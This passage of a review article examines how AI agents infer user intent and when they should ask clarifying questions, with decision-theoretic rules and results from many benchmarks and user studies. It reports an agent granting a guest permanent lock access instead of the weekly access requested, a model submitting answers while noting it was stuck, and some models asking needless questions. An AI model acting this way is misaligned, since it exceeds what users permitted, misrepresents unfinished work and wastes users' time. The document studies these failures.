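| Vita (orders and bookings) | 0.23 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| PAST-Bench (new tasks) | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| SkillEvolBench (new tasks) | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The low scores without any history show that little of what these users wanted could be inferred from the request alone. Most of the improvement came from having the earlier conversation in any form. LiveAsset clearly improved scores further when the agent repeated a task, but hardly at all on new tasks. With DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, it scored lower on PAST-Bench than the full record did (0.87 against 0.96).

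When Liu and colleagues removed the stored explanations and kept only the requirements, the share of requirements met fell by 3 to 14 percentage points. An agent that knows why a user wanted something can judge better whether the reason applies again.

Real users may be harder to learn from, because the simulated ones could see the criteria the test would later score and kept giving feedback until they were satisfied or the conversation reached its limit. LiveAsset also checks the agent's work only after its tool calls have taken effect, so it can have a draft rewritten before the user sees it but can't stop a deletion.

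### Where inference runs out

If two kinds of user would choose the same words equally often, the likelihoods cancel and the posterior equals the prior. The request is then no evidence of which kind of user wrote it, as with the unstated limit on colleagues' branches. Behavior can be ambiguous too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that many different reward functions can usually explain the same behavior.

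An agent can also fail to consider the right intent. The branches calculation included only two intents, but a user might want to delete only branches older than a year. Leaving an intent off the list gives it a prior of zero, which no evidence can raise. CLIPS has to enumerate every possible goal, which works when the goals are four gems but not when they include everything a programmer might want.

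The prior usually describes other people. Frank and Goodman had to measure theirs on a separate group, and the 0.8 in the branches example is a share of all users. An agent that relies on it will do well on average but repeatedly misread the same minority. A user who always means the server too would have to say so every time. A record of that user's corrections helps, but habits change, and a preference from one project may be wrong in the next. Even if 95% of a company's programmers let the agent clear the server, they can't give permission on behalf of the next programmer.

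A further risk is that an agent will favor the interpretation that lets it finish. Feng and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a smart-lock agent to let a guest in every week. The lock supports temporary and permanent access, but not weekly access. The agent, which ran on GPT-4o-mini, granted permanent access. Hardly anyone who wanted that would ask for weekly visits, so the likelihood of this reading was close to zero. Its one advantage was that the agent could carry it out. (The example doesn't reveal whether the agent preferred a reading it could complete or just misunderstood the lock's options.)

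CLIPS calculates what the person wants before it chooses an action. A language model may do both in the same reasoning, so the goal of finishing the task can influence how it interprets the request. A designer could have the agent write down the user's likely intents before it learns what the tools can do, or give that job to a second model that has no task to complete. In the lock example, the list would have contained "every week" and not "permanently", and the agent could have told the user that the lock doesn't offer weekly access.

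## Deciding whether to ask

If an agent is still unsure what the user wants after trying to infer it, it can ask. The answer can prevent an hour of repairs, but sometimes a sensible guess would inconvenience the user less than the question.

### The basic rule

Suppose an agent's best guess about a request is wrong with probability *p*, and a wrong guess costs the user *L* minutes more than a right one. If the agent acts at once, the expected cost is *pL*. A question costs the user *c* minutes, after which the agent knows what to do. It should therefore ask when

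*pL* > *c*

If a question takes one minute and a mistake wastes an hour, the agent should ask whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds 1 in 60. If a mistake wastes only two minutes, the agent should ask only when it is more likely to be wrong than right. A fixed rule such as "ask when less than 90% sure" doesn't account for this difference.

The rule assumes that the user knows the answer and gives it, and that the agent understands it. Each assumption can fail:

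- *The user doesn't know.* If the user knows the answer with probability *k*, and the agent otherwise falls back on its guess, it should ask only when *kpL* > *c*. For the manager who couldn't say what they needed on the Henderson account, *k* was close to zero.
- *The user doesn't reply.* Someone who starts a long task and goes home can't answer until morning. Unless the agent has other work to do meanwhile, the question costs a night, not a minute.
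- *The agent misreads the answer.* If this happens with probability *e*, the condition becomes (*p* − *e*)*L* > *c*. A vague question can leave *e* as high as *p*. If the agent asks "Shall I delete the old ones?" and the user types "yes", the agent knows no more than before.

Averaging minutes also assumes that the user is neutral about risk. Many people would spend two minutes to avoid a 1-in-60 chance of losing an hour, even though the average loss is only one minute. For such cases, decision analysts can define the value of information as the most a person should pay for it, which is one of the definitions in *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*.

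### What the old branches are worth asking about

For "clean up old branches", the agent assigned a posterior probability of 0.87 to the user wanting only local branches deleted and 0.13 to them wanting the server's deleted too. Suppose asking a question takes 1 minute. Finding and restoring server branches deleted by mistake would take 60 minutes, while asking again if the agent wrongly left them would take the user 2.

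The expected time lost is 0.13 × 2 = 0.26 minutes if the agent deletes only the local branches, and 0.87 × 60, or about 52 minutes, if it deletes both. Asking takes one minute, so deleting only the local branches is the best option.

In the basic rule, *L* has to be the loss if the best available action turns out to be a mistake. Using 60 minutes would give 0.13 × 60 = 7.8 and favor asking, but an agent that leaves the server alone doesn't risk that loss.

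The best choice depends on how likely it is that the user wants the server's branches deleted too. The table includes 0.55 and 0.67, the probabilities that followed from the user's earlier complaint about the server.

| Probability that the user wants both deleted | Delete local only | Delete both | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | **0.26** | 52.2 | 1 |
| 0.55 | 1.10 | 27.0 | **1** |
| 0.67 | 1.34 | 19.8 | **1** |
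| 0.99 | 1.98 | **0.6** | 1 |

Asking is best when the probability is between 50% and about 98%. If a question took more than about 1.9 minutes, asking would never be best.

Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) discusses such choices using LookOut, a program that helped people schedule meetings. According to Mutlu's summary of the analysis in a university lecture, two threshold probabilities separate doing nothing, opening a dialog and acting without asking.

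In the table's last row, the agent deletes the server's branches without asking, even though one user in a hundred hasn't permitted it. A designer who wants explicit permission for every change to the server has to require the agent to ask, regardless of the numbers.

### Reversible first steps

Before asking, an agent should look for a step that is right under every plausible reading, or easy to undo if the reading is wrong. Deleting only the local branches is such a step, and the user can still have the server's branches deleted later. Backups can also make a step easier to undo. If the agent saved the server's branches first, so that restoring them took 3 minutes instead of 60, and the probability that the user wanted both sets deleted was 0.67, the expected time lost by deleting both would be 0.33 × 3 = 0.99 minutes, about the same as for asking.

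Some requests have no such step. If a user has two colleagues named Maria and asks the agent to send one of them a contract, the agent can prepare the message but can't send part of it.

Starting work also uses up some of the value of a later answer. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, express this as a limit:

value of an answer at time *t* ≤ value at the start × (1 − *C*(*t*))

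*C*(*t*) is the share of the agent's actions so far that depended on the missing fact. The formula treats those actions as permanent, so an agent that can undo its work has more time to ask.

The researchers measured the effect of timing by removing a detail from each of 84 tasks and supplying it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the usual number of actions. The table gives the chance that at least one of three attempts at a task succeeded, on a benchmark of short tool-using tasks.

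| Missing detail | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | In the original request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| An input, such as a data source | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

Details about the goal and details about inputs both lost about three quarters of their benefit between 10% and 30% of the way through the task, and an input supplied at 30% improved success by just 0.03. These figures only partly support Gulati and colleagues' conclusion that details about the goal lose nearly all their value after 10% of the task, while details about inputs keep theirs until about halfway. On a code-repair benchmark, by contrast, supplying a missing constraint at 90% still raised success from 0.56 to 0.68.

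For larger projects, *SWE-Clar* (2026) compared agents that asked all their questions before coding with agents that could keep asking as they worked. With one model, 30 tasks succeeded only when the questions came first, and 7 succeeded only when the agent could keep asking. With the other model, the counts were 29 and 3. One suggested reason is that an agent confuses its old assumptions with the user's later answers.

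### Choosing which question to ask

An agent with several possible questions needs to compare them. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, extend the basic rule to do this. Let *V* be the expected value of the best action given what the agent currently believes. The value of question *q* is

VoI(*q*) = Σ P(*y* | *q*) × *V*(after answer *y*) − *V*(now)

The sum is over the possible answers. The agent subtracts the time asking takes, then asks the question with the highest result, or acts without asking if no result is above zero. With the original posteriors for the branches, an answer would save 0.26 minutes and asking would take 1 minute, so the net value is −0.74 minutes.

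In their system, a language model estimates the probabilities, including how likely the user is to give each answer. They tested the system on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. Without any tuning, it matched or beat the best alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned those alternatives to each task. When a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correctly guessed animal, the system kept asking questions for longer in the diagnosis task.

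It did worse when the penalty for asking was high. In one set of guessing games, at the highest penalty, it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0. Dong and colleagues also apply the same penalty to every question, although a user's tenth interruption is probably more annoying than the first.

Another way to rank questions is by *expected information gain*, which measures how much an answer should reduce the agent's uncertainty about the user's intent *M*:

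EIG(*q*) = *H*(*M*) − Σ P(*y* | *q*) × *H*(*M* | *y*)

*H* is entropy, measured in bits.

In the branches example, suppose the probability that the user wants the server included is 0.67, and the agent considers it equally likely that "old" means merged or untouched for months. A clear answer about the server would provide 0.91 bits and one about "old" would provide 1 bit, so asking about "old" has the higher expected information gain. But if the same twelve branches fit both meanings, the answer about "old" would change nothing, while the answer about the server would save 1.34 minutes.

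*CLAIM* (2026) uses a version of information gain. It groups a model's possible answers by meaning and chooses the question that most reduces the entropy across the groups. *CONTRA* (2026), a method for coding agents, runs code as part of its search for questions whose answers would change what the program does. This criterion would give an agent a reason to skip the question about "old".

### Training agents to ask useful questions

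Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, train a small model to ask questions on behalf of a larger agent. After each tool call, the small model either asks the user something or stays silent. The reward for question *Q* and answer *A* is

*R* = (1/*n*) × [log P(*G* | *x*, *Q*, *A*) − log P(*G* | *x*)]

*G* is a written statement of the user's true goal, *n* is its length in tokens (the word fragments that models process), and *x* is the conversation so far. The reward is positive if the exchange raises the probability the model assigns to the true goal, and zero if the model doesn't ask. During training, a simulated user reveals details only in reply to specific, relevant questions, so vague questions receive little reward.

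The researchers trained the model on retail tasks and tested it with five agents on 115 new retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The average success rate rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, and the model asked about 1.2 questions per task. An untrained model more than four times the size asked 2.6 questions per task, and the success rate was 23.0%. The airline tasks showed a larger gain of 5.4 percentage points, but that means each agent completed, on average, fewer than three more of the 50 tasks.

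It mattered that the reward compared the model's belief after the answer with its earlier belief. When the model was trained only to make the goal probable after the answer, one of the agents succeeded 12.8% of the time, compared with 15.4% without questions. Even when given the user's full intent from the start, this agent succeeded only 18% of the time, so questions about intent could not have prevented most of its failures.

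*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) rewards an assistant for recovering details that a request left out. The researchers start with a detailed description of a photograph, hide between 1 and 15 details, and have a language model rewrite the rest as an ordinary request. The assistant questions a simulated user, then writes its own description, and is rewarded according to the share of hidden details it includes. The researchers run 32 conversations for each request and reinforce the assistant's behavior in those that score above the average for that request.

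When the trained assistant could ask as many questions as there were hidden details, it recovered 78.2% of the details, compared with 27.7% before training. When neither version could ask questions, they recovered 13.6% and 14.8%, so the assistant had learned to ask better questions rather than to guess better. It was less good at deciding when to stop asking, and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less, depending on the conditions, when it could choose the number of questions. Training with simulated users who might stop answering at any point did not clearly help the assistant with such users later.

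*CLEAT*, by contrast, measures whether asking improves the final result. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, define the value of asking about topic *z* after conversation *h* as

*g*(*h*, *z*) = *Q*(*h*, *z*) − *V*(*h*)

*Q* is the expected result if the agent asks about *z* now, and *V* is the expected result if it proceeds as usual, which may include asking something later. To estimate the difference, the researchers copy a conversation at one point, run some copies with the question and some without, and compare the two groups' average scores. The simulated user has the same hidden goal in every copy.

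The researchers use these comparisons to train two models together. A small controller learns to predict *g*, and the agent learns to choose good questions and use the answers. They then collect new comparisons with the improved agent, because an agent that uses answers better gains more from asking. After training, the controller picks the topic with the highest predicted value and asks about it only if that value is above zero.

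With a 4-billion-parameter model, *CLEAT* had the highest average score in all ten test settings. It reached 63.7% on a travel-planning test, where the best alternative reached 50.5%, but in two settings its lead was less than one percentage point. When the researchers used information gain instead of predicted value to choose which questions to explore during training, scores were lower in all six settings they tested, and in two they were lower than with no guidance. This directly supports the point about "old" branches, although the users were simulated.

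None of these three training signals includes a general penalty for taking the user's time. *CLEAT* penalizes interaction only where a benchmark specifies a penalty, so when a question carries none, the controller asks even if it predicts a tiny benefit. A designer could instead set the threshold at *c*, but would first have to measure how much of a burden a question is.

### What questions cost users

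Pranav M R and colleagues tested their assistant on 76 people in a preregistered study. Each person completed six rounds, three with the trained assistant and three with the original model. In each round, they saw a photograph, wrote a request for a matching image, and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked.

| Average per round | Original model | Trained assistant |
|---|---|---|
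| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Words in the dialogue | 195 | 267 |

The trained assistant also produced images that matched the photographs better. Its questions were about 21 words longer, and people's answers about 17 words longer, so counting questions alone would overstate how much work it saved. People could see the photograph throughout, so they were unusually likely to know the answers.

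An assistant's questions can also change how carefully people check the result. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a smart lock or an apartment. Half of them answered two questions before seeing the assistant's recommendation, and the other half saw it immediately. Two of each person's three recommendations broke a stated requirement. For example, one recommended lock could be installed by the user, as requested, but would arrive after the deadline.

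| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reading the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Wrong recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Satisfaction, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |

Few people found the questions a burden, and they rated the extra effort at 2.8 out of 7. But those who answered questions accepted more recommendations, both correct and wrong. The gap between acceptance rates for correct and wrong recommendations hardly changed (22 points and 24), so they were no worse at telling the two apart. This group accepted 60% of the wrong recommendations when the error concerned a topic the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it concerned another topic.

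This suggests counting both the time a question takes and the time lost to extra mistakes that users accept after answering it. If the finished work has a 1-in-10 chance of containing another mistake that wastes an hour, and users accept 13 percentage points more of such mistakes, the expected extra loss is 0.1 × 0.13 × 60 = 0.78 minutes. That would nearly double the total time for a one-minute question. The estimate is rough, because the people in the study had nothing at stake. Zheng and colleagues also can't separate the effect of answering questions from that of seeing a recommendation that reflects the answers.

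*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 users of coding agents. Of these, 57% said they wanted the agent to pause when instructions were ambiguous, and 65% before changes to critical, live or security-sensitive code. Among developers who had stepped in because an agent misunderstood a task, 66% wanted a pause for ambiguity, compared with 40% of the others. However, 63% of all respondents found at least half of the listed supervision activities very or extremely demanding.

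Timing affects the burden too. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites a 65-person study in which preference was 90% for a programming assistant that accounted for the current state of the work and 47% for a persistent version.

### Assumptions, plans and drafts

Instead of asking, an agent can *state an assumption* and proceed: "I deleted the twelve local branches and left the server's copies. Shall I remove those too?" The user has to reply only if the assumption was wrong. If reading the note takes *r* minutes, a correction takes *c* and undoing the work takes *u*, the expected cost is

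*r* + *p*(*c* + *u*)

If the probability that the user also meant the server's branches is 0.55, the note takes 0.1 minutes to read, and a correction takes one minute, the expected time is 0.1 + 0.55 × 1 = 0.65 minutes. That is less than asking first (1 minute) or silently deleting only the local branches (1.10 minutes). Nothing has to be undone, because the agent did too little rather than too much. If the agent had deleted the server's branches and then announced it, *u* would be about 60.

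*Showing a plan* lets the user check several assumptions before the agent acts, so it suits long tasks with some irreversible steps. But the user has to spot any mistake in the plan, while a question directs them to the doubtful assumption. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Developers who inspected the exact code changes were less likely to approve often without close review for four of the seven types. A plan that lists the branches by name probably gives users more to check than one that says "remove outdated branches".

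A *draft* works best when users can recognize what they want but can't describe it. The manager in the Henderson case might have rejected the risk analysis after seeing half a page of it. Drafts take more of the agent's time than questions do, and they are safe only while they haven't taken effect, as with an unsent email or a change on its own branch.

An agent can also attach its open questions to the draft. *CONTRA* includes an add-on for Claude Code that shows developers the choices the request left unresolved, along with the alternatives. Developers can then review these choices in the finished code instead of settling each one beforehand.

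## How well current agents ask

To follow any rule about when to ask, an agent must recognize what it doesn't know. If a user says "delete the old branch" in a project with three old branches, an agent that asks well notices that all three fit, asks which one the user means, and deletes that one. If the project has only one old branch, the agent deletes it without asking. Researchers have tested each of these abilities, mostly with a simulated user who knows the answer.

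### Noticing that something is missing

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents notice when a request lacks detail. It used 500 problem reports from Python projects that human reviewers had judged complete enough to act on. GPT-4o shortened each report, keeping the technical terms but dropping most of the detail. Agents then received either the full or the short version, with a note about asking questions, and the researchers recorded whether they asked any in their first three turns.

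The note had three versions. The mildest said the agent could ask if anything was unclear, and the strongest said questions were critical to success.

| Model | Short reports without a question, mild note | Full reports with a question, mild note | Short reports without a question, strong note | Full reports with a question, strong note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
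| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Only Sonnet 4 made fewer errors of both kinds when the note was stronger. Llama asked about almost everything, whether or not the report was complete, while Qwen never asked.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates are a poor guide to agents in late 2026. The large improvement from Sonnet 3.5 to Sonnet 4 with the mild note suggests newer models may do better. But the test was fairly easy, because the short reports looked very different from the full ones.

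Newer research agents, which search the web and write long answers, also miss gaps in users' queries. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, first studied what people leave out. Three junior researchers put questions from their own work to an agent and reworded them until they were satisfied with the answer. In 176 of 203 cases, the final query contained information that the first one lacked, usually a limit on the scope, a precise term or a preference about the answer. Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from queries in three existing benchmarks.

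The table covers the vaguest versions, and each range runs from the lowest to the highest benchmark.

| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption | Showed no awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 13–18% | 8–33% | 55–74% |
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2–1% | 13–51% | 48–87% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.5–2% | 6–18% | 80–93% |

With these queries, the answers scored 26% to 65% lower on meeting the original request. In the two agents whose citations the researchers could check, the citations supported the text about as often as before, so a user may receive a well-sourced answer to a different question. For example, one query asked about an inhaled drug for bleeding after tonsil surgery. When the researchers removed the mention of surgery, the answer was mostly about patients who cough up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

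In three of four comparisons, answers that stated an assumption lost more quality than those that showed no awareness of a gap in the query. This doesn't mean that stating an assumption does harm, since agents may be more likely to notice large gaps. The products may also partly explain the low rates of asking. Nobody had told these agents that a query might be incomplete, and the public version of DR Tulu can't continue a conversation after its first answer.

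Whether an agent asks also depends on what is missing. In *AM-Bench*, Huang and colleagues found that agents asked a question in 31.8% of runs when the goal was missing, 15.6% when context such as a data source was missing, and 4.9% when a constraint was missing. This fits the explanation *UnderSpecBench* suggests, that agents ask when they can see a specific gap, and a missing constraint seldom leaves one.

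Agents can miss a gap in a request more easily when the wording is vague than when the detail is left out. When the request in *AM-Bench* included an ambiguous goal instead of none, agents asked a question in only 13.2% of runs. Similarly, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) observed in *LHAW* that replacing a detail in a task with a phrase such as "the file" often led agents to make a confident wrong assumption, while deleting it could make the gap easier to notice.

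### Finding the gaps without asking about everything

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), penalizes agents for needless questions as well as missed ones. Otherwise, an agent could find most gaps in a request by asking about every detail, which few users would put up with. The benchmark's 300 tasks involve writing software or querying databases, and each contains three to five gaps, where information is missing, ambiguous or contradictory. In one task, the agent must count "quick pit stops" in racing data, but nothing defines "quick".

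An agent can find many of the gaps only after it starts work. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps when it could explore the data, but only 11% when it had just the written task. An agent that asks all its questions before starting would therefore miss most of them.

The score, Ask-F1, combines two measures. Recall is the share of gaps that the agent resolves by asking, and precision is the share of its questions that concern one of those gaps:

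Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so its score is only 14.5%.

| Model | Recall, database | Precision, database | Ask-F1, database | Recall, software | Precision, software | Ask-F1, software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 14% | 55% | 22% | 24% | 57% | 33% |
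| GPT-5.4 | 23% | 54% | 32% | 27% | 52% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59% | 36% | 45% | 36% | 48% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61% | 54% | 58% | 35% | 26% | 30% |

With complete information, the models solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks and 67% to 85% of the software tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to ask for missing information, they solved 5% to 39% of the database tasks and 1% to 9% of the software tasks. Success fell so far partly because an agent must resolve every gap in a task to solve it. If an agent had a 61% chance of finding each gap, independently of the others, it would find all four gaps in a task about one time in seven.

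Agents that notice a gap don't always ask about it. A language model sorted the failed attempts into three broad types, one of which it called alignment failures. In 45% of its failures of that type, Opus 4.6 acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. The GPT models more often worked confidently from a false belief, so they had no apparent reason to ask.

The precision figures may be somewhat too low, because the simulated user replied "irrelevant question" to any question that didn't match a gap on the researchers' list, even one a colleague would have considered sensible. Every task also had several gaps, so the test doesn't measure how often these models ask questions when nothing is missing.

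*LHAW* provides more evidence on needless questions. Pu and colleagues made 285 incomplete versions of office, software and tool-using tasks by removing one or two details from each, then ran agents on them to find out which details mattered. Every attempt failed on 121 versions, results varied on 94, and agents reliably worked out what was missing on 70.

| Model | Attempts with a question, tool use | Office tasks | Software |
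|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 87% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 79% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 18% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 32% | 0% |

GPT-5.2 usually asked more questions per attempt too. A language model judged that GPT-5.2 asked too much in 38% of the attempts in which it asked anything, compared with 8% to 22% for the other models. Yet in *HiL-Bench*, the two GPT models found the fewest gaps. The tests used different GPT versions and different kinds of gap, but the contrast is a reason not to call one company's models "over-askers" based on a single benchmark.

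A short note about the user can change how often an agent asks questions. On the tool-using tasks, Pu and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was sitting beside it waiting for questions, or that the user was very busy and should hear only about essential matters. The agent asked 266 questions in 300 attempts with the first note and 124 with the second. Access to the user raised its average score for partial progress by 25.6 points with the first note and 16.7 with the second, so the agent kept about two thirds of the benefit while asking fewer than half as many questions.

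### Asking about the right thing, and in time

Another part of *Ambig-SWE* required agents to ask questions about the short reports. It then compared summaries of what each agent knew before and after the answers, and scored how much the meaning had changed.

| Model | Questions per task | Information gained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 Coder | 6.02 | 0.179 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.03 | 0.171 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.61 | 0.101 |

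Sonnet 4 learned almost as much as Qwen from a third fewer questions. It explored the code first and asked only about what it couldn't find there, while Qwen asked immediately, even about details it could have found in the code. Llama's questions were often too general to get much information. Deepseek asked about technical details that the person reporting a problem might well not know.

In *LHAW*, the judge found fault with the quality of the questions in 45% to 97% of the attempts in which the agent asked any, depending on the model. The most common fault was packing several questions into one. Some of these faults may not bother people, since a busy user might prefer one message with two short questions to two interruptions.

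Agents can also ask good questions too late. Gulati and colleagues measured how the benefit of an answer changes during a task. They also let three models decide when to ask in 300 sessions of office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, and its first question came on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average at the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

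Gulati and colleagues conclude that no model asked at the best time, but their evidence for when that is comes mainly from short tool-using tasks. On the office tasks used in these sessions, supplying a missing detail about the goal didn't help at any point. The chance of success in three attempts was 0.08 to 0.12 with the detail and 0.12 without it. So the study doesn't show that the models would have succeeded more often if they had asked sooner.

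The researchers also conclude that an answer after the midpoint is worse than no answer, but this contradicts their finding that late answers helped in code repair.

Early answers did save work. On the office tasks, an agent that got the answer 10% of the way through had taken no actions that a fully informed agent did not take. When the answer came 90% of the way through, such actions before the answer made up 22% of the agent's actions.

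### Using the answer

Even a well-timed answer helps only if the agent acts on it. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues required models to ask questions about the short reports, every model solved more problems than it did without asking, but fewer than with the full reports. Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its full-report success rate, Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 about 80%, Deepseek 59% and Llama 54%.

Qwen sometimes asked which files needed changing, received the answer, and then searched the code for the same files anyway, which is direct evidence that it didn't use what it had learned. It solved 52% of the problems for which it had obtained file locations and 55% of the others. Sonnet 3.5 solved 60% with file locations and 38% without. These comparisons are rough because the models chose when to ask about locations, so the problems where they asked may have been easier or harder than the rest.

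*LHAW* also found a clear loss. On the tool-using tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved every task with complete instructions, 47% with details missing, and 78% with details missing but the option to ask questions. (The perfect score is because the researchers had chosen tasks that the model could solve.) The remaining gap combines questions that the agent never asked, questions about the wrong things, and answers that it didn't use. The judge found that models had misread the reply in 8% to 30% of the attempts with questions, which suggests that unused answers account for a real but smaller part of the gap.

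Answers about missing constraints were especially useful in these tasks, where access to the user raised success by 29 to 45 percentage points. *LHAW* and *AM-Bench* use "constraint" for different things, which explains why their results may seem to conflict. In *LHAW*, it often means a threshold or a definition, such as what makes a customer a "top customer". An agent can't list the right customers without it, so it has a reason to ask. In *AM-Bench*, a constraint is typically a rule about what the agent may open or change, and the agent can finish the task without learning of it.

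### An estimate of what answers are worth

The agents in *AM-Bench* received no replies, so Huang and colleagues had to estimate what answers would have achieved. If an agent asked a question during a run, they replaced the result of that run with the average result of the same model, in the same software, on the complete version of the same task. They left the other results unchanged. For one run, the estimate is

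*J*′ = (1 − *C*) × *J* + *C* × *F*

*J* is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed, *C* is 1 if the agent asked and 0 if it didn't, and *F* is the average success with complete information.

| What was unclear | Success observed | Success estimated with answers |
|---|---|---|
| Goal, ambiguous | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal, missing | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context, ambiguous | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context, missing | 19.4% | 29.1% |
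| Constraint, ambiguous | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraint, missing | 0.0% | 3.2% |

The average gain is about 15 percentage points for goals, 8 for context and 3 for constraints. When nothing was unclear, agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs.

The method assumes that a single question recovers all the information missing from the request, and that the agent then performs as if it had known it from the start. Agents in *Ambig-SWE* and *LHAW* usually did worse than that, so the 15 points are probably an optimistic estimate of what answers to these agents' questions would achieve.

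The agents' questions reached 37% of the failures that full information could be expected to prevent when the goal was missing, but only 4% when a constraint was missing. These figures are not a limit on what better asking could achieve, because most runs contained no question. In the few runs where an agent did ask about a missing constraint, asking turned an estimated 65% or so from failures into successes, so the main problem with missing constraints is that agents hardly ever ask about them.

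### The model and the software around it

Huang and colleagues also compared how often agents asked across five models and four agent programs. Averaged over the unclear requests, the rate ranged from 6.8% (GPT-5.6 Luna) to 18.2% (DeepSeek V4 Pro) across models, and from 8.5% (OpenClaw) to 26.6% (NullClaw) across programs. The researchers conclude that asking varied more with the program (standard deviation 7.4 percentage points) than with the model (3.9 points).

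That conclusion depends on one program, NullClaw. Its rate was far above those of the other three, which were all between 8.5% and 10.7%. When the researchers left NullClaw out, the standard deviation fell to 0.9 points across programs and 2.7 across models, so the model mattered more.

How often an agent asks appears to depend on the combination of the model and the program it runs in. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47% of runs in NullClaw but only 3% in OpenClaw, while GPT-5.6 Sol asked in 11% and 19%. In UnderSpecBench, which used a third program, DeepSeek-v4 asked in under 2% of runs. A company that tests how a model asks in one program and then ships it in another therefore learns little about what its users will see.

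### Users who always know the answer

*Ambig-SWE*, *LHAW*, *HiL-Bench* and the timing study all used simulated users who could supply the missing detail. These users reply at once and never get impatient, however many questions the model asks. The results can show whether a model finds and uses information it can get by asking, but not whether a real person would have wanted the question.

Simulated users can also be less helpful than people. The one in *HiL-Bench* rejects any question that doesn't match an item on the researchers' list, and the one in *LHAW* tells the agent to use its best judgment when asked about anything except the removed details. A colleague might guess what the agent needed from a poorly aimed question and tell it. The tests could therefore understate how useful such questions are while overstating how readily users reply.

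The gaps are also artificial. When experimenters remove a detail, they know the right answer, but real users may not have decided yet, like the manager in the Henderson case. Trinh and colleagues also rejected tasks that models could often solve without asking, so guessing looks worse in their test than it would on a typical request.

The tests also don't measure how often real requests have important gaps, which determines what share of an agent's questions are useful. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 requests lack something the agent needs. At the error rates in *Ambig-SWE*, Sonnet 4 with the strong note would ask about 82 of those and 27 of the complete requests, so three quarters of its questions would be useful. Sonnet 3.5 did best with the middle note, when it missed 9% of the short reports and asked about 24% of the full ones. At those rates, it would ask about 91 incomplete requests and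 216 complete ones, so only 30% of its questions would be useful.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared their short reports with real ones that reviewers had judged incomplete, and the real ones contained more code, error messages and half-finished sentences. An agent may miss a gap more easily in a detailed report than in a two-line summary.

Wen and colleagues wrote shortened queries that were closer to real requests. When they paired these with the junior researchers' own first attempts, GPT-4o identified the machine-made query only 58% and 54% of the time in two tests, where guessing would give 50%. This is encouraging, but the real queries came from three people, and a stronger model might have spotted more differences.

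### Agents with real users

Evidence from actual use avoids these problems, but nobody knows for certain what the users meant. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code from late 2025 and early 2026. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. (New users interrupted in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%.)

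Claude also classified the reasons why the agent had stopped:

| Reason for stopping | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

In practice, the agent does ask questions, and it asks more when the work is harder. Anthropic cautions that it may still ask needlessly or at the wrong moment. It may ask less now that auto mode, which discourages clarifying questions, is the default.

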